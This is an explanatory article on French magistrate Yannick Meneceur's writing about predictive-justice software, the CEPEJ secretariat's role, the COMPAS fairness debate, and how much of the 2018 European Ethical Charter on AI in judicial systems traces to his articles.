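# Yannick Meneceur and the CEPEJ Secretariat on Artificial Intelligence in the Courts

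## Who is Yannick Meneceur, and what does the CEPEJ secretariat do?

Yannick Meneceur is a French magistrate who writes on the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) and its use in the courts. In the late 2010s he worked in Strasbourg for the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ, from its French initials), a Council of Europe body that compares national court systems and adopts guidance for them. The CEPEJ adopted a European Ethical Charter on AI in judicial systems in December 2018. In the months before that, Meneceur published articles on "predictive justice", the commercial name for software that estimates how a court will decide a case. He and a CEPEJ colleague, Clementina Barbaro, published a further article in 2019, and his book, *L'intelligence artificielle en procès* ("Artificial Intelligence on Trial"), came out in May 2020.

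Meneceur was therefore writing about a subject while his own institution was preparing a text on it. How readers should interpret this depends on who drafts the CEPEJ's texts and who makes the decisions.

### The Council of Europe and the CEPEJ

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation founded in 1949 and separate from the European Union. Its 46 member states are all parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, and people who believe a state has violated their rights under the Convention can take their case to the European Court of Human Rights. The Council had 47 members until it expelled Russia in March 2022, so texts from Meneceur's years there give the older figure. Its main decision-making body is the Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers or their diplomats, and a Secretary General runs the organisation.

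The Committee of Ministers created the CEPEJ on 18 September 2002. Under the Council of Europe's *Resolution Res(2002)12 establishing the European Commission for the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ)* (2002), each member state appoints an expert with in-depth knowledge of how courts work, and these experts hold the votes. They meet in plenary at least once a year, and they may set up working groups and invite outside specialists. They compare the results of national court systems using common statistics, look for improvements, and help states that ask for it. They produce reports, surveys, opinions and guidelines, none of which binds a state. Article 2 of the statute rules out any supervisory or monitoring role. If the members see a need for a new legal instrument, they can suggest the subject to the Council's steering committees, which draft these instruments for the Committee of Ministers to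 adopt.

The statute provides only that the Secretary General supplies the secretariat and that it assists the CEPEJ. In *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial Activities*, the judge Giacomo Oberto (2024) describes how the secretariat has for many years collected court data from the member states through a network of national correspondents. Its staff also write up the working groups' meetings, according to the cover of the CEPEJ's *Meeting Reports* (2022). The CEPEJ's published staff list names a secretary for each of the working groups on evaluation, quality of justice, the effectiveness of proceedings, and cyberjustice and AI. The secretariat also assists at plenary meetings. *45th CEPEJ plenary meeting* (2025), an account by the international union of judicial officers (UIHJ), reports that the president, Francesco de Pasquale, chaired the December 2025 plenary with the assistance of the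 CEPEJ's secretary, Muriel Décot, and the whole secretariat.

The CEPEJ's 2016 guidelines on "cyberjustice", meaning the use of digital technology in the work of the courts, are a good example of how its texts are produced. Harold Epineuse, an outside expert, did the preparatory work, the working group on quality of justice used it to prepare the guidelines, and the plenary adopted them on 7 December 2016, according to the CEPEJ document. Similarly, outside experts signed the long study in the first appendix of the 2018 Charter, and the national members adopted the Charter. The rules specify who votes but not who finds the experts, prepares the papers or rewrites a paragraph between two meetings, so an official who services a working group may well shape a text in ways that don't show up in the voting.

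### Meneceur's career and Barbaro's role

In France, "magistrate" covers both judges and prosecutors. Meneceur was a prosecutor. In an interview with the software company Avenue Code shortly before the 2020 book came out, he said he had led work against cybercrime and counterfeiting and then managed an IT project inside the justice ministry. The published biographies give no dates for these early posts. He also holds an analyst's qualification from the IRA de Lille, a school for French public administrators.

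Meneceur told Avenue Code about the ministry project, in which new software for the criminal courts was to replace older tools with a single national database. The old programs looked dated but suited their users, while the new one was heavier and required them to enter more information. Meneceur thought the staff were right to object, because they were losing something so that a higher level of the administration could gain. Others saw the objections as plain resistance to change. He concluded that a digital project has to bring its users a benefit they can see, and that sometimes the right decision is to give up on the digital solution.

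The dates are firmer from 2018. Slides dated 2 May 2018 list Meneceur as special adviser at the CEPEJ and secretary of its SATURN Centre, which deals with the length of court proceedings. A September 2018 byline describes him as a magistrate on secondment to the CEPEJ, and one from October describes him as a "policy adviser" of the Council of Europe and associate researcher at the Institut des Hautes Études sur la Justice, a French research institute. His work had broadened by 2020. SEEDIG's *Yannick Meneceur*, a speaker's biography from a regional forum on internet governance, gives his post as adviser on digital transformation, and he told Avenue Code that he had moved from digital technology in the courts to the regulation of such technologies in general. ActuIA's *Yannick Meneceur*, a profile from 2021 or later on a French AI news site, describes him as a head of division at the Council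 of Europe, by then on leave from the magistracy.

Meneceur has since returned to the French justice system. An undated curriculum vitae from the Université de Strasbourg, which lists a November 2024 book on generative AI and the legal professions, describes him as an inspector of justice and a part-time associate lecturer. A late 2025 biography by the Ordre des avocats à la Cour de cassation, the bar of France's highest civil and criminal court, lists the same two posts and a third, associate expert at the Robert Badinter Institute. In June 2026, his author page on Cairn.info, a platform for French-language journals, still listed the lectureship and the institute. His doctoral thesis at Paris-Saclay appears to be unfinished, since he was still a candidate in late 2025. It covers the international and European regulation of AI and is supervised by Alexandra Bensamoun.

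Clementina Barbaro was more directly involved with the Charter. In *Clementina Barbaro*, a short biography for an institute on digital accountability, Bussemaker (2019) writes that Barbaro is a lawyer who has worked for the Council of Europe since 2002 and was "closely involved in the elaboration" of the Charter as secretary of the CEPEJ working group on quality of justice. By September 2019 Barbaro was also co-secretary of the Council's new Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which was to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. The CEPEJ records that Barbaro presented the Charter to the French national bar association that month, as special adviser on justice and new technologies.

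Barbaro and Meneceur's article appeared in *Les Cahiers de la Justice* in July 2019, with later versions in Italian and English. The Strasbourg curriculum vitae lists Meneceur as the article's main author. On the Cairn.info page, Barbaro is the only co-author listed with a CEPEJ affiliation. Neither Barbaro nor Meneceur was on the CEPEJ's staff list in August 2026.

### From court computing to AI

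The CEPEJ took up AI as part of its long-standing work on information technology. The 2002 resolution already included the promotion of information technology among the principles behind the new body, and Meneceur (2018) traces the history from there in *Le numérique, levier essentiel d'une meilleure efficacité et qualité de la justice*, an essay published that September in the journal *Enjeux numériques*. He starts from the position that the Council of Europe's various bodies had developed over the years, that courts should use information technology as long as people keep their right to a fair trial and to an effective remedy. He proposes to consider open data and AI in light of that position.

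Much of the essay's evidence comes from the CEPEJ's *Use of information technology in European courts* (2016), which studied the situation in 2014. The working group on evaluation, under the French judge Jean-Paul Jean, scored each country from 1 to 3 on its equipment, its legislation and its project governance, for a total between 3 and 9. The group then compared levels of development and spending with two measures of court performance. The clearance rate is the number of cases a court resolves divided by the number it receives. The disposition time is the number of cases pending at the end of the year divided by the number resolved during it, times 365. For example, a court that resolves 1,000 cases and has 500 pending at the end of the year has a disposition time of about 183 days.

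Meneceur reports that the states that had spent most on computing did not consistently process cases better. Three things seemed to matter more than spending: an overall policy that covered working processes, project teams that stayed close to users, and studies of what earlier investments had yielded. The examples support this, though as anecdotes they are weaker evidence than the statistics. Estonia and Norway had case-management systems that worked and that staff accepted. Belgium spent heavily on a project called Phénix that never came into being, and Albanian courts hardly used their system. In 2014, Portugal had to pass emergency laws to extend procedural deadlines because its system, Citius, was malfunctioning.

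The cyberjustice guidelines therefore urged states to stop thinking in terms of equipment and to steer innovation as a strategy. On publishing them, the CEPEJ (2016) wrote that people had often taken digital tools for a guarantee of efficiency, and "not always rightly". Meneceur had learned a similar lesson at the ministry. The writing on AI that followed came from people who had already watched expensive court software fail, which helps to explain its tone.

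### Open data and "predictive justice" in France, 2016 to 2018

The occasion was a change in French law. Until 2016, French rules provided for the publication of lower-court decisions only when they were of particular interest. Articles 20 and 21 of the Law for a Digital Republic, of October 2016, instead required courts to release almost all their decisions, except those that people outside the case have no right to see. The decisions were to be released as open data, in databases that anyone may download and process. At conferences in 2016 and 2018, the first president of the Cour de cassation promoted the expected gains: the public would know more about what courts do, trends in case law would become visible, and judges would do better work because they knew that others were watching.

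Meneceur is sceptical of this in the September essay, partly on practical grounds. The courts had no uniform information system from which to collect the decisions, and no fully automatic way to replace the names in them with letters. He also doubts that open data makes justice transparent to the public. Strictly speaking, open data means a link to a raw database, which few citizens can use. Transparency then depends on third parties who process the data, and someone has to pay them. Most of them were private firms with professional customers such as lawyers, insurers and corporate legal departments, so any effect on the court system as a whole was hard to measure.

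Meneceur also disagrees with those who expected the mass of decisions to yield a norm of its own, a "norme issue du nombre" (roughly, a norm born of numbers). He argues that even if a scale of typical awards can be derived from past cases, it cannot prescribe what a judge must do, and he cites a 2013 ruling of the Cour de cassation that such scales may not replace the law.

Several of the new legal technology firms, or "legaltechs", claimed that they could predict the outcome of a case. In 2018 Meneceur found no sign that judges in any Council of Europe state used such software in their daily work, leaving aside tools that estimate a person's risk of reoffending, such as HART in Britain. Courts in the appeal districts of Douai and Rennes had, however, tested predictive software for a year with a panel of judges in civil cases. Unfortunately, the essay mentions this trial without its results,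 which would have been the nearest thing to direct evidence of how French judges found the software. Meneceur relies instead on how the technology works. It finds correlations between groups of words and does not model legal reasoning. He ends by announcing that the CEPEJ will examine the new tools objectively and adopt an ethical charter by the end of the year.

A 2025 report on AI for the French justice ministry, available from the government's public information site, Vie publique, sets predictive justice aside as a hackneyed question. The report finds no reason for the ministry to take it up, except to demonstrate its limits and counter any harmful effects.

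### What the software does

Meneceur gives a fuller explanation in the October 2018 article *Les systèmes judiciaires européens à l'épreuve du développement de l'intelligence artificielle*, where he contrasts two generations of AI. In an expert system, people work out the rules that govern some piece of reality and program them by hand. In machine learning, the computer searches a large quantity of data for correlations and groupings, without rules written by people, and builds a statistical picture of whatever the data describe.

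In his example, a machine uses records of air temperatures and ice cream sales in a city to find the link between them. The resulting model can estimate how many ice creams a seller can hope to sell at a given spot when it is 25 degrees. People still have to choose the data, look for biases in them and decide which correlations reflect a cause. If sales are much higher at one spot than at the others, the cause may be the heat or a very good ice cream maker there.

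The technique is the same for court decisions. Meneceur's example is the payment that a French court may order one spouse to make to the other on divorce, to offset a gap in their standards of living. The inputs are facts such as the length of the marriage, the spouses' jobs, ages and health, and the difference in their wealth. The output is the sum that the court awarded. The machine builds a model from many such cases. Given the facts of a new divorce, the model produces a probability that the court will order a payment and a range of likely amounts.

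In Meneceur's account, "predictive justice" (also called "quantified" or "actuarial" justice) is only a set of probabilities for lawyers, legal departments or insurers, often about a dispute whose facts someone has already put into legal categories. He calls this a modest ambition that would deserve no criticism if it did not feed the fantasies of so many public decision-makers.

A footnote on the first page of the October article states that the study is the author's personal analysis and does not commit the Council of Europe. Such notices are routine for officials who publish. Nobody can cite the article as the CEPEJ's position, since only a vote of the national members produces one. If a passage resembles the Charter, which the members adopted two months later, the resemblance alone cannot show whether Meneceur brought the idea to the CEPEJ or picked it up there.

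The September essay has no such notice. Meneceur signed it with his CEPEJ affiliation, devoted most of it to the Council of Europe's studies, and announced what the CEPEJ would do next. It is best read as an official presenting the institution's work, along with some of his own doubts about open data and prediction.

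## Why does Meneceur doubt that software can predict what a court will decide?

Meneceur accepts that software can calculate probabilities from past judgments, but he doubts that these probabilities explain why courts decide as they do. He also fears that lawyers and judges will come to treat a frequent outcome as a rule. He made this argument in February 2018 in "Quel avenir pour la justice prédictive ?" ("What future for predictive justice?"), published in the legal weekly *La Semaine juridique*. He developed the argument in the October 2018 article, and in 2019 he and Barbaro wrote about AI and "judicial memory" under the subtitle "The great misunderstanding".

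*Le raisonnement par algorithmes* (Rouvière, 2018), a law professor's review of the February article and two others, gives the main steps of Meneceur's argument. The first is that correlating groups of words is not legal reasoning, a point Meneceur repeated in the September essay. The software's statistics also depend on their context and can produce spurious correlations. Judges, however, interpret the law, which for Meneceur means checking that a solution is valid, not deducing it.

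### Correlation, cause and the text of a judgment

In Meneceur's divorce-payment example from October, a technician can also search the judgments for other influences on the award, such as adultery or an excessive claim. If awards are higher in judgments that mention adultery, the judges may have been punishing it, or it may come up more often in bitter cases between wealthy spouses. Meneceur argues that cause and effect are fairly easy to study in things that can be physically measured, such as air temperature, but that correlations between words in a judgment are much harder to interpret.

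This is a good argument against using the software to explain what judges do. It is weaker as an argument against forecasting, because a forecast only needs a stable pattern. An ice cream seller who knows that one corner always sells well can order stock without knowing why. But forecasts can become unreliable when the reason for the pattern no longer holds. In the courts, a new statute or a reversal of precedent could have this effect, and a model trained on older cases would go on forecasting the old result.

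Judgments are also hard to use as data, according to *Artificial intelligence and judicial systems*, a set of Council of Europe slides from May 2018. (The slides name no author, but the file name contains "yannick".) The judge selects the relevant facts from a raw account, applies rules that do not fit together perfectly, and then sets out the reasoning as a syllogism, with a rule, the facts and a conclusion. The slides describe the written reasoning as "more of an a posteriori narrative", which does not isolate everything that led to the decision.

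Legal theorists had held similar views for decades. Licoppe and Dumoulin (2019), in *Le travail des juges et les algorithmes de traitement de la jurisprudence*, mention the "new rhetoric" school, which sees the reasons in a judgment as a justification meant to convince readers rather than a description of the judge's thinking.

The slides also discuss the best-known experiment of the time, which a team including researchers from University College London published in October 2016. The team's program analysed 584 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. It identified groups of words and sorted them by how often they appeared in judgments that found a violation and in those that did not. It then tried to infer from the text whether the Court had found a violation. Random guessing would be right half the time. The slides give a success rate of 79% when the program worked from the facts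 and 62% when it worked from the section in which the Court applies the Convention.

The weaker result on the legal section fits Meneceur's view that such software does not follow legal reasoning, but it doesn't prove it. The legal sections may repeat the same formulas whatever the outcome, which would give the program little information for predicting it.

The bigger problem is that the program worked from the Court's own account of the facts, taken from the finished judgment, so it did not predict anything in the ordinary sense. A lawyer who wants a forecast has only the case file, before any judge has decided which facts matter. The study still made a strong impression in France, where Barraud (2017), in *Un algorithme capable de prédire les décisions des juges*, asked whether justice was heading for "robotisation".

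### When an average becomes a norm

Meneceur's other main objection applies however accurate the software is. In October he wrote that some entrepreneurs treat its results as norms, when they are an imperfect and slanted reflection of a reality that people should first try to describe and understand. The Council of Europe slides call this a "performative" effect, meaning that a forecast can help cause the outcome it predicts.

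Suppose courts have awarded between €20,000 and €60,000 in a certain kind of case, with an average of €40,000. Lawyers who know the average ask for something close to it, and judges who know it feel safer awarding it. The new judgments go into the next version of the database, and the range narrows even though nobody decided that the law required €40,000.

This objection gets stronger as the software improves, since a judge can dismiss a poor forecast more easily than a good one. But Meneceur overstates it when he compares reducing law to numbers with a digital coup d'état. French judges had been using numerical aids for years. Licoppe and Dumoulin describe an Excel grid that one court's employment division used to set compensation for unfair dismissal, based on the employee's age and length of service. A group of judges also kept a national reference table for bodily injuries up to date.

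These aids had already caused a similar argument. The judges whom Licoppe and Dumoulin interviewed wanted awards to be consistent, but they insisted on their independence and worried about the "lazy judge" who would just apply the table. Some court presidents opposed giving the injury table to lawyers because they feared judges would be "locked in" to it. With the new software, control moved from judges to private firms. Judges had written the grids and could revise them, whereas private firms developed the software and sold it to lawyers and companies.

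### COMPAS and two meanings of fairness

Meneceur's main example of harm is COMPAS, a Northpointe product that criminal courts in some US states consult when deciding on pre-trial detention or sentences. It estimates the risk that a person will reoffend within two years, using a 137-item questionnaire with no questions about ethnicity. Because COMPAS forecasts a defendant's behaviour, it is only partly comparable to the French products, which estimate what a court will decide.

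In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of nearly 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Meneceur reports that 61% of COMPAS's predictions were correct, but that it tended to overstate the risk for Black defendants. Among people who reoffended, it had rated white people as low risk twice as often as Black people. Northpointe replied that ProPublica had misread the data, and that people with high-risk scores had the same risk of reoffending whatever their ethnicity.

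Krishna Gummadi, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute in Saarbrücken, argued that the two findings do not contradict each other. Northpointe had looked at how often the tool was right about the people it flagged, and ProPublica at the people it flagged wrongly.

Both can be correct. In an invented example, 50 people in one group of 100 go on to reoffend, as do 20 in another group of 100. In each group, the tool flags 80% of the people who reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags reoffend.

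| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People who do not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| People the tool flags | 50 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 16 |
| Wrong flags | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong flags as a share of non-reoffenders | 20% | 5% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, as Northpointe said. Yet a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get one in Group A. In general, if *p* is the share of the group that reoffends, *v* the share of flags that are correct and *c* the share of reoffenders that the tool catches, then:

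share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*

When *v* and *c* are the same for both groups, the result depends only on *p*. To bring Group A down to 5% while keeping 80% of its flags correct, the designers would have to limit the tool to catching 10 of the 50 reoffenders.

Meneceur blames the disparity on the way the tool combined its data, including where people lived, which indirectly gave weight to ethnicity. That may have contributed, but the disparity also appears in the invented tool, which has no such data, so removing the suspect questions might not have been enough.

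His conclusion holds up better. Somebody has to choose between the two kinds of fairness, and he thinks the law and the courts should make that choice, not private designers. The courts had not been eager to make it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had found that a judge with a COMPAS score still had full discretion, and in June 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the defendant's appeal.

Meneceur expects the same problem in civil cases. He suggests testing whether predicted divorce payments vary with where the parties live when their marriages and finances are equivalent, but he reports no result. This test would need the kind of statistical analysis of judgments that the new firms were offering.

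### The trial at Rennes and Douai

The judges who tested predictive software in the Rennes and Douai appeal courts in 2017 saw no "added value" for their work, according to the Council of Europe slides. Licoppe and Dumoulin describe what appears to be the same trial in more detail. They use the pseudonym "PréviCompute" for the product and do not name the court they studied, but the year, the two appeal courts and the civil cases all match. They say the trial lasted about three months, while Meneceur wrote in his September essay that it lasted a year.

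They interviewed the firm's project leader twice and spoke to four of the judges, about half of those who took part. All four had tried the software occasionally and lost interest. It returned too many irrelevant results and did not let them usefully add their own search criteria. Some of the trouble had little to do with prediction, since the courts' computers were so old that many judges saw only a degraded version of the interface.

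The judges were, however, interested in looking up their own decisions and comparing themselves with the average. The project leader remembered one judge nudging another and pointing out that he was below average, as she had already told him. The judges also thought the software could help lawyers decide what to ask for, and so encourage settlements in standard cases.

The trial had only four volunteers and used an early product, so it can't settle much, but it suggests that French judges would not defer to software they found unhelpful. It doesn't test Meneceur's fear about norms, because a tool that judges have stopped using can't influence them. One of the judges thought that colleagues in the lower courts, who deal with many kinds of case, might find a statistical average harder to resist than specialists on appeal would. In *La transformation numérique de la justice*, a study of court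 technology published in December 2025, Meneceur (2025) attributes the disappointment with Predictice at Rennes to rushing private tools into the courts.

### The case for the software

Rouvière thinks the critics were attacking science fiction. Lawyers had known for years that nobody could program legal reasoning, because attempts with expert systems had failed. Nobody can predict an outcome with certainty, but lawyers can anticipate it rationally and already do so when they organise case law into patterns. He compares algorithms to the medical scanner, which improved diagnosis without replacing it. In his view, the user remains responsible for applying the data sensibly to the case.

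Part of Rouvière's reply does not apply to Meneceur's argument, which is about machine learning, not hand-written rules. Rouvière also says little about the pressure on a judge who departs from a published average. But he is right that software can be useful without reasoning like a judge.

The best argument for predictive software concerns people who never reach a judge. An insurer that handles thousands of claims knows roughly what courts award, but an accident victim usually doesn't. One of the judges in Licoppe and Dumoulin's study said that insurers' first offers tended to be systematically lower than what courts awarded in similar cases. If an insurer offers €10,000 and the software shows that comparable victims received between €14,000 and €18,000, the victim has a reason to refuse. Even an estimate that is somewhat inaccurate and doesn't explain the judges' reasoning can be better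 than no information.

The same figures can reveal inconsistent judging. If two courts award very different sums for similar injuries, nobody can challenge the difference until someone has measured it. This is an objection to Meneceur's worry about averages, because he has to explain why the existing variation should be protected. Some of that variation reflects differences between cases, but some may only reflect which judge heard them.

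In October Meneceur accepted that data science could contribute to the analysis of case law, as long as nobody turned the results into prescriptions. The Council of Europe slides list compensation scales and support for online dispute resolution among the possible uses, given good data, certified algorithms and access to a judge. He mainly disagrees with the supporters about whether people will keep treating an estimate as only an estimate.

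Hyde, Delaborde and colleagues (2025) later took up the same issue in *Droit et intelligence artificielle*. They evaluated two French products for the IERDJ, a public institute that funds research on law and justice. France's national testing laboratory took part, as did the products' publishers, LexisNexis and Lexbase. The team also ran an experiment in a first-instance court in a large city. They avoid the word "predictive" as misleading and prefer "prévisionnelle", which is closer to "forecasting".

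JurisData Analytics, from LexisNexis, and LegalMetrics, from Lexbase, both give averages, medians and ranges from comparable past cases, but their methods of selecting those cases differ. With JurisData Analytics, people label the decisions by hand and users search by detailed criteria. With LegalMetrics, software labels the decisions and users narrow their search by theme. The two products could therefore compare the same dispute with different sets of cases and produce different averages, so the figure depends partly on the publisher's choices.

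Hyde and colleagues distinguish these products from the more ambitious "virtual judges", a category they take from *Comment le numérique transforme le droit et la justice* (Godefroy, Lebaron and Lévy-Vehel, 2019). Virtual judges are mathematical models of past rulings that produce a range of possible outcomes for a new case. A range is a more realistic aim than a single answer if different judges might decide the same case differently.

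Hyde and colleagues consider it indisputable that these tools reduce the time lawyers spend on research. But they ask whether the tools will give lower-court decisions the force of a norm, or even become a source of law themselves. Meneceur had raised this concern in 2018, and now a team that included two of the publishers was raising it too. By the time the report appeared, LegalMetrics no longer existed and LexisNexis planned to replace JurisData Analytics with a product based on generative AI.

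### What large language models change

In the December 2025 study, Meneceur writes that the enthusiasm for statistics on case outcomes has calmed down. A footnote describes his February 2018 article as having gone against the discourse of the time. The article did go against what software firms and some senior judges were saying, but many legal authors were also sceptical. All three articles that Rouvière reviewed in 2018 were critical, and Rouvière saw in them a "general feeling" of distrust.

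Meneceur has since turned to generative AI. The subtitle of his November 2024 book for legal professionals refers to "la langue des probables" (the language of the probable), and a 2025 article describes AI in justice as an "approximation industry". Both phrases keep his 2018 emphasis on probability. A large language model does generate text by repeatedly estimating which fragment of a word should come next, but we can infer less from this about what the software can do than we could when programs counted groups of words.

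Some of his 2018 claims have dated as a result. He wrote that a model trained for one task could hardly be applied to others, but a single language model can now summarise a file, search for precedents and draft a judgment. The claim that statistical software cannot produce legal reasoning has also dated. In *Artificial intelligence and the reasoning of judges*, Vergès and Vial (2025) tested whether generative AI could understand a legal situation, reach an appropriate decision and write the judgment. They found that it had some real legal skills but many flaws in reliability and security.

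Meneceur's view of judgments now partly weakens his argument. If judges write their reasons after deciding, to justify the decision, then a language model that writes convincing reasons is doing something judges also do. Critics can't dismiss the model's reasons just because they may not show how it reached the result. They need to ask whether the reasons are legally sound and open to challenge.

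The limits of the data have changed less. Published judgments still omit the deliberations and any arguments the judge left out. The number of judgments that follow a rule also still doesn't show how much authority the rule has. The highest court may change the law in a single ruling, while thousands of earlier first-instance judgments follow the old rule. A model that learns mainly from the volume of text may then give the old rule too much weight. Developers can reduce the problem by having the model retrieve the leading rulings before it answers, but then people have to decide which rulings qualify as leading.

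Experiments in which AI models decide cases do not show whether the models can predict what a court will decide. In October 2025, law students at the University of North Carolina argued an invented criminal case before a jury made up of ChatGPT, Grok and Claude. The trial showed how such a jury might work, but because the case was invented, there was no real verdict to compare with the models' verdict. Vergès and Vial also tested whether AI could decide a case well, but a sound decision may be a poor forecast if the court in question tends to decide otherwise.

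A language model tested on old judgments may have read the results during training. A fair test would use case files as they stood before the hearing, from cases that courts decided after the model's training ended. It would then compare the model's probabilities with the actual outcomes and with experienced lawyers' estimates. If the model were more accurate than the lawyers, lawyers and insurers would have good reason to use it. Judges would find it harder to decide whether to use it, because a judgment that departs from a forecast is harder to explain when the forecast is more reliable.

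## How much of the 2018 Charter can be traced to this writing?

Much of the Charter matches what Meneceur published in 2018, and a few passages match sentence for sentence. But the Charter doesn't name him as an author, and the published texts don't show who wrote the shared passages first.

### The named authors

Two experts signed the long study in the first appendix of the CEPEJ's *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems* (2019): Xavier Ronsin, first president of the Rennes court of appeal, and Vasileios Lampos, a computer scientist at University College London. Agnès Maîtrepierre, a judge who sat on the Council of Europe's data protection committee, also contributed. Five others helped refine the text: the court researcher Francesco Contini, the law professor Francesco De Santis, the philosopher Jean Lassègue, the former Dutch judge Dory Reiling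 and the criminologist Aleš Završnik.

Neither Meneceur nor Barbaro is on the list, and the five principles have no named author. According to the CEPEJ's *Cyberjustice and AI* page, the working group on quality of justice prepared the Charter. Barbaro was that group's secretary, while Meneceur was secretary of another CEPEJ body, the SATURN Centre.

Ronsin and Lampos both knew the subject at first hand. Ronsin's court was one of the two that had tested predictive software in 2017. Lampos had co-written the UCL experiment on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which gives their criticism of it more weight. They object that the program worked from the judges' own wording, and they note that a real forecast would also have to cover admissibility, since the Court rejected or struck out some 70,000 applications in 2017.

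The secretariat's only credit is for research on existing tools. In April 2018 the CEPEJ had surveyed its members and civil society about AI in the courts, but few replied. The inventory in the study therefore relies on "research conducted by experts and the secretariat" in public sources. It lists eight products, including Doctrine.fr, Predictice, Luminance and HART. All eight also appear in Meneceur's October article, along with others that the Charter leaves out. Both texts explain in much the same way that official surveys miss private software because the CEPEJ's contacts work mostly for public bodies and know only the tools those bodies use. The products were well known, so the match doesn't prove that Meneceur compiled the list, but it is what one would expect if he had helped with the research.

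### Six draft principles and five adopted ones

The Charter's five principles are respect for fundamental rights; non-discrimination; quality and security; transparency, impartiality and fairness; and "under user control". Two months before the CEPEJ adopted them, Meneceur published six principles of his own, which he described as exploratory.

| Meneceur's draft, October 2018 | Closest part of the Charter, December 2018 | Main difference |
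|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Non-discrimination | The Charter also encourages the use of machine learning to combat discrimination |
| Fair trial and effective remedy | Fundamental rights; user control | Meneceur adds that lawyers and judges should not be liable merely for departing from the software's proposal |
| Preventing profiling; protecting dignity and privacy | No separate principle | The Charter deals with the profiling of judges in its appendices |
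| Assessing the impact on rights at the design stage | Fundamental rights; quality and security | Meneceur's workshops with lawyers and social scientists become mixed project teams |
| Data quality and security | Quality and security | Almost none in the wording on data |
| Transparency, neutrality and fairness | Transparency, impartiality and fairness | Meneceur also wants free access to the training data and published error rates |

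The passage on data is the closest match. Meneceur wrote that training data drawn from court decisions should come from certified sources and stay unaltered until the learning mechanism uses them. The whole process should be traceable, to ensure that no change had affected the content or meaning of a decision. It should also be possible to store and run the models in secure environments that guarantee the system's integrity. The Charter contains the same three sentences in the same order. The main change in the English edition is that "must" replaces "should" in the second and third.

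The passages on transparency are nearly as close. Both list requirements, explained in brackets, to be balanced against trade secrets or intellectual property. In both, transparency means access to the design process and neutrality means the absence of bias. For the last requirement, Meneceur has "loyauté", which he explains as putting the general interest first, while the Charter has fairness and intellectual integrity, explained as "prioritising the interests of justice". The French edition of the Charter keeps his word "neutralité", which became "impartiality" in English.

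Two people working separately from the same reading would be unlikely to write three matching sentences in a row. Either one text is based on the other, or both are based on a common draft.

The main principle the Charter dropped is the one on profiling. Meneceur would have ruled out any processing that helped to build profiles of judges, lawyers, parties or witnesses in a way that threatened their privacy, dignity or safety, or put pressure on them. The Charter's main addition is the principle of user control, which requires that legal professionals be able to review the decisions and data behind a result and remain free to depart from it. People must also be told whether a proposed solution is binding and whether AI has already processed their case, and they may object and have a court hear the case directly.

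User control did, however, have a partial precedent in Meneceur's fair-trial principle, which required judges to stay responsible for their decisions and not to base their reasons on a software proposal alone. The heading of the Charter's principle also requires designers to "preclude a prescriptive approach", and prescriptiveness was his main objection to treating averages as norms.

### The study and the earlier articles

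In October, Meneceur referred readers to his February article for why correlations between words cannot model a judicial decision or explain a judge's behaviour. Chapters 4 and 5 of the CEPEJ study cover these subjects and discuss whether AI can model legal reasoning in advance and explain judges' behaviour in retrospect. Chapter 3, on how the technology works, uses the example of a divorce payment, with adultery among the possible influences, as he did in October. Both texts also use a pair of diagrams to contrast expert systems with machine learning.

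Footnotes in chapters 3 and 4 record visits to web pages, including the page for the UCL experiment, on 14 and 30 December 2017. Someone was therefore collecting sources for these chapters about two months before *La Semaine juridique* published Meneceur's article on 12 February 2018, and nearly a year before the CEPEJ adopted the Charter. A sentence in chapter 9 describes research tools as beyond the scope of "this article". That wording may be a slip, or it may be left over from a text that began as an article.

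The overlap goes beyond these chapters. In chapter 2, on open data, the passage about France covers much the same points as Meneceur's September essay, in much the same order. It starts with the 2016 law and the benefits that the Cour de cassation promised, then moves to the difficulty of collecting judgments and removing names. Next comes the question of whether a large number of decisions can create a norm, and the passage ends with doubts about a model in which private firms process public data and sell the results. Chapter 4 also echoes the Council of Europe slides from May 2018. The slides describe a judge's written reasons as "more of an a posteriori narrative", and the chapter has "more a matter of an a posteriori account".

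The study does more than repeat Meneceur's work under other names. It gives the length of the trial at Rennes and Douai as three months, not the year given in his September essay. Ronsin, whose court took part, was well placed to know. The slides mention the software's lack of "added value", but the study criticizes it more strongly, for producing some absurd results because it confused words that merely appeared in a judgment with the reasons that had decided the case.

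### How the overlap could have come about

The simplest explanation for chapters 3 to 5 is that the study drew on Meneceur's article. He would have done the reading in December 2017, published the article in February and then passed his material to the experts. This would account for the matching questions, the dates in the footnotes and the stray reference to an article. But the dates also fit the reverse order. CEPEJ staff may have started a working paper in December, and Meneceur may then have used it to write an article under his own name.

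The principles in Meneceur's October article are more likely to have come from work on the Charter than the other way around. In September he had announced that the CEPEJ would adopt a charter by the end of the year, so the working group may well have had a draft when the article appeared. His six principles could then be a personal version of a text that several people were already discussing.

Shared sources explain some of the similarity, but not the matching sentences. Meneceur's listed sources include the Toronto and Montreal declarations on AI, a report by the CNIL (the French data protection authority) and Google's seven AI principles. The CEPEJ text also cites the Montreal declaration and the CNIL report. Anyone who read such documents in 2018 could have been led to write about discrimination and transparency.

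At least one shared idea, the need to work from certified originals, came from neither text. Both cite a talk for it, given by Jean-Paul Jean, the chair of the CEPEJ's evaluation group, at the Cour de cassation in October 2016. The people involved also knew one another's work. Lassègue, who commented on the study, was an associate researcher at the same French institute as Meneceur and was interviewed in the journal issue that carried the October article.

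Meneceur probably wrote or helped write part of the material behind chapters 3 to 5. It is harder to tell whether the wording of the principles came from him. Dated drafts could settle both questions, as could an account from Meneceur, Barbaro or Ronsin of who wrote what.

### How the Charter grades the uses of AI

In the second appendix, the CEPEJ sorts uses of AI into four grades. The grades are advice to states and developers and have no legal force.

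| Grade | Uses |
|---|---|
| To be encouraged | Better searching of case law; chatbots and document templates that help people find and use the law; statistics and projections for running courts |
| Possible, with considerable precautions | Compensation scales; support for out-of-court settlement; online dispute resolution; identifying where crimes are being committed |
| Only after further scientific study | Profiling judges; anticipating court decisions |
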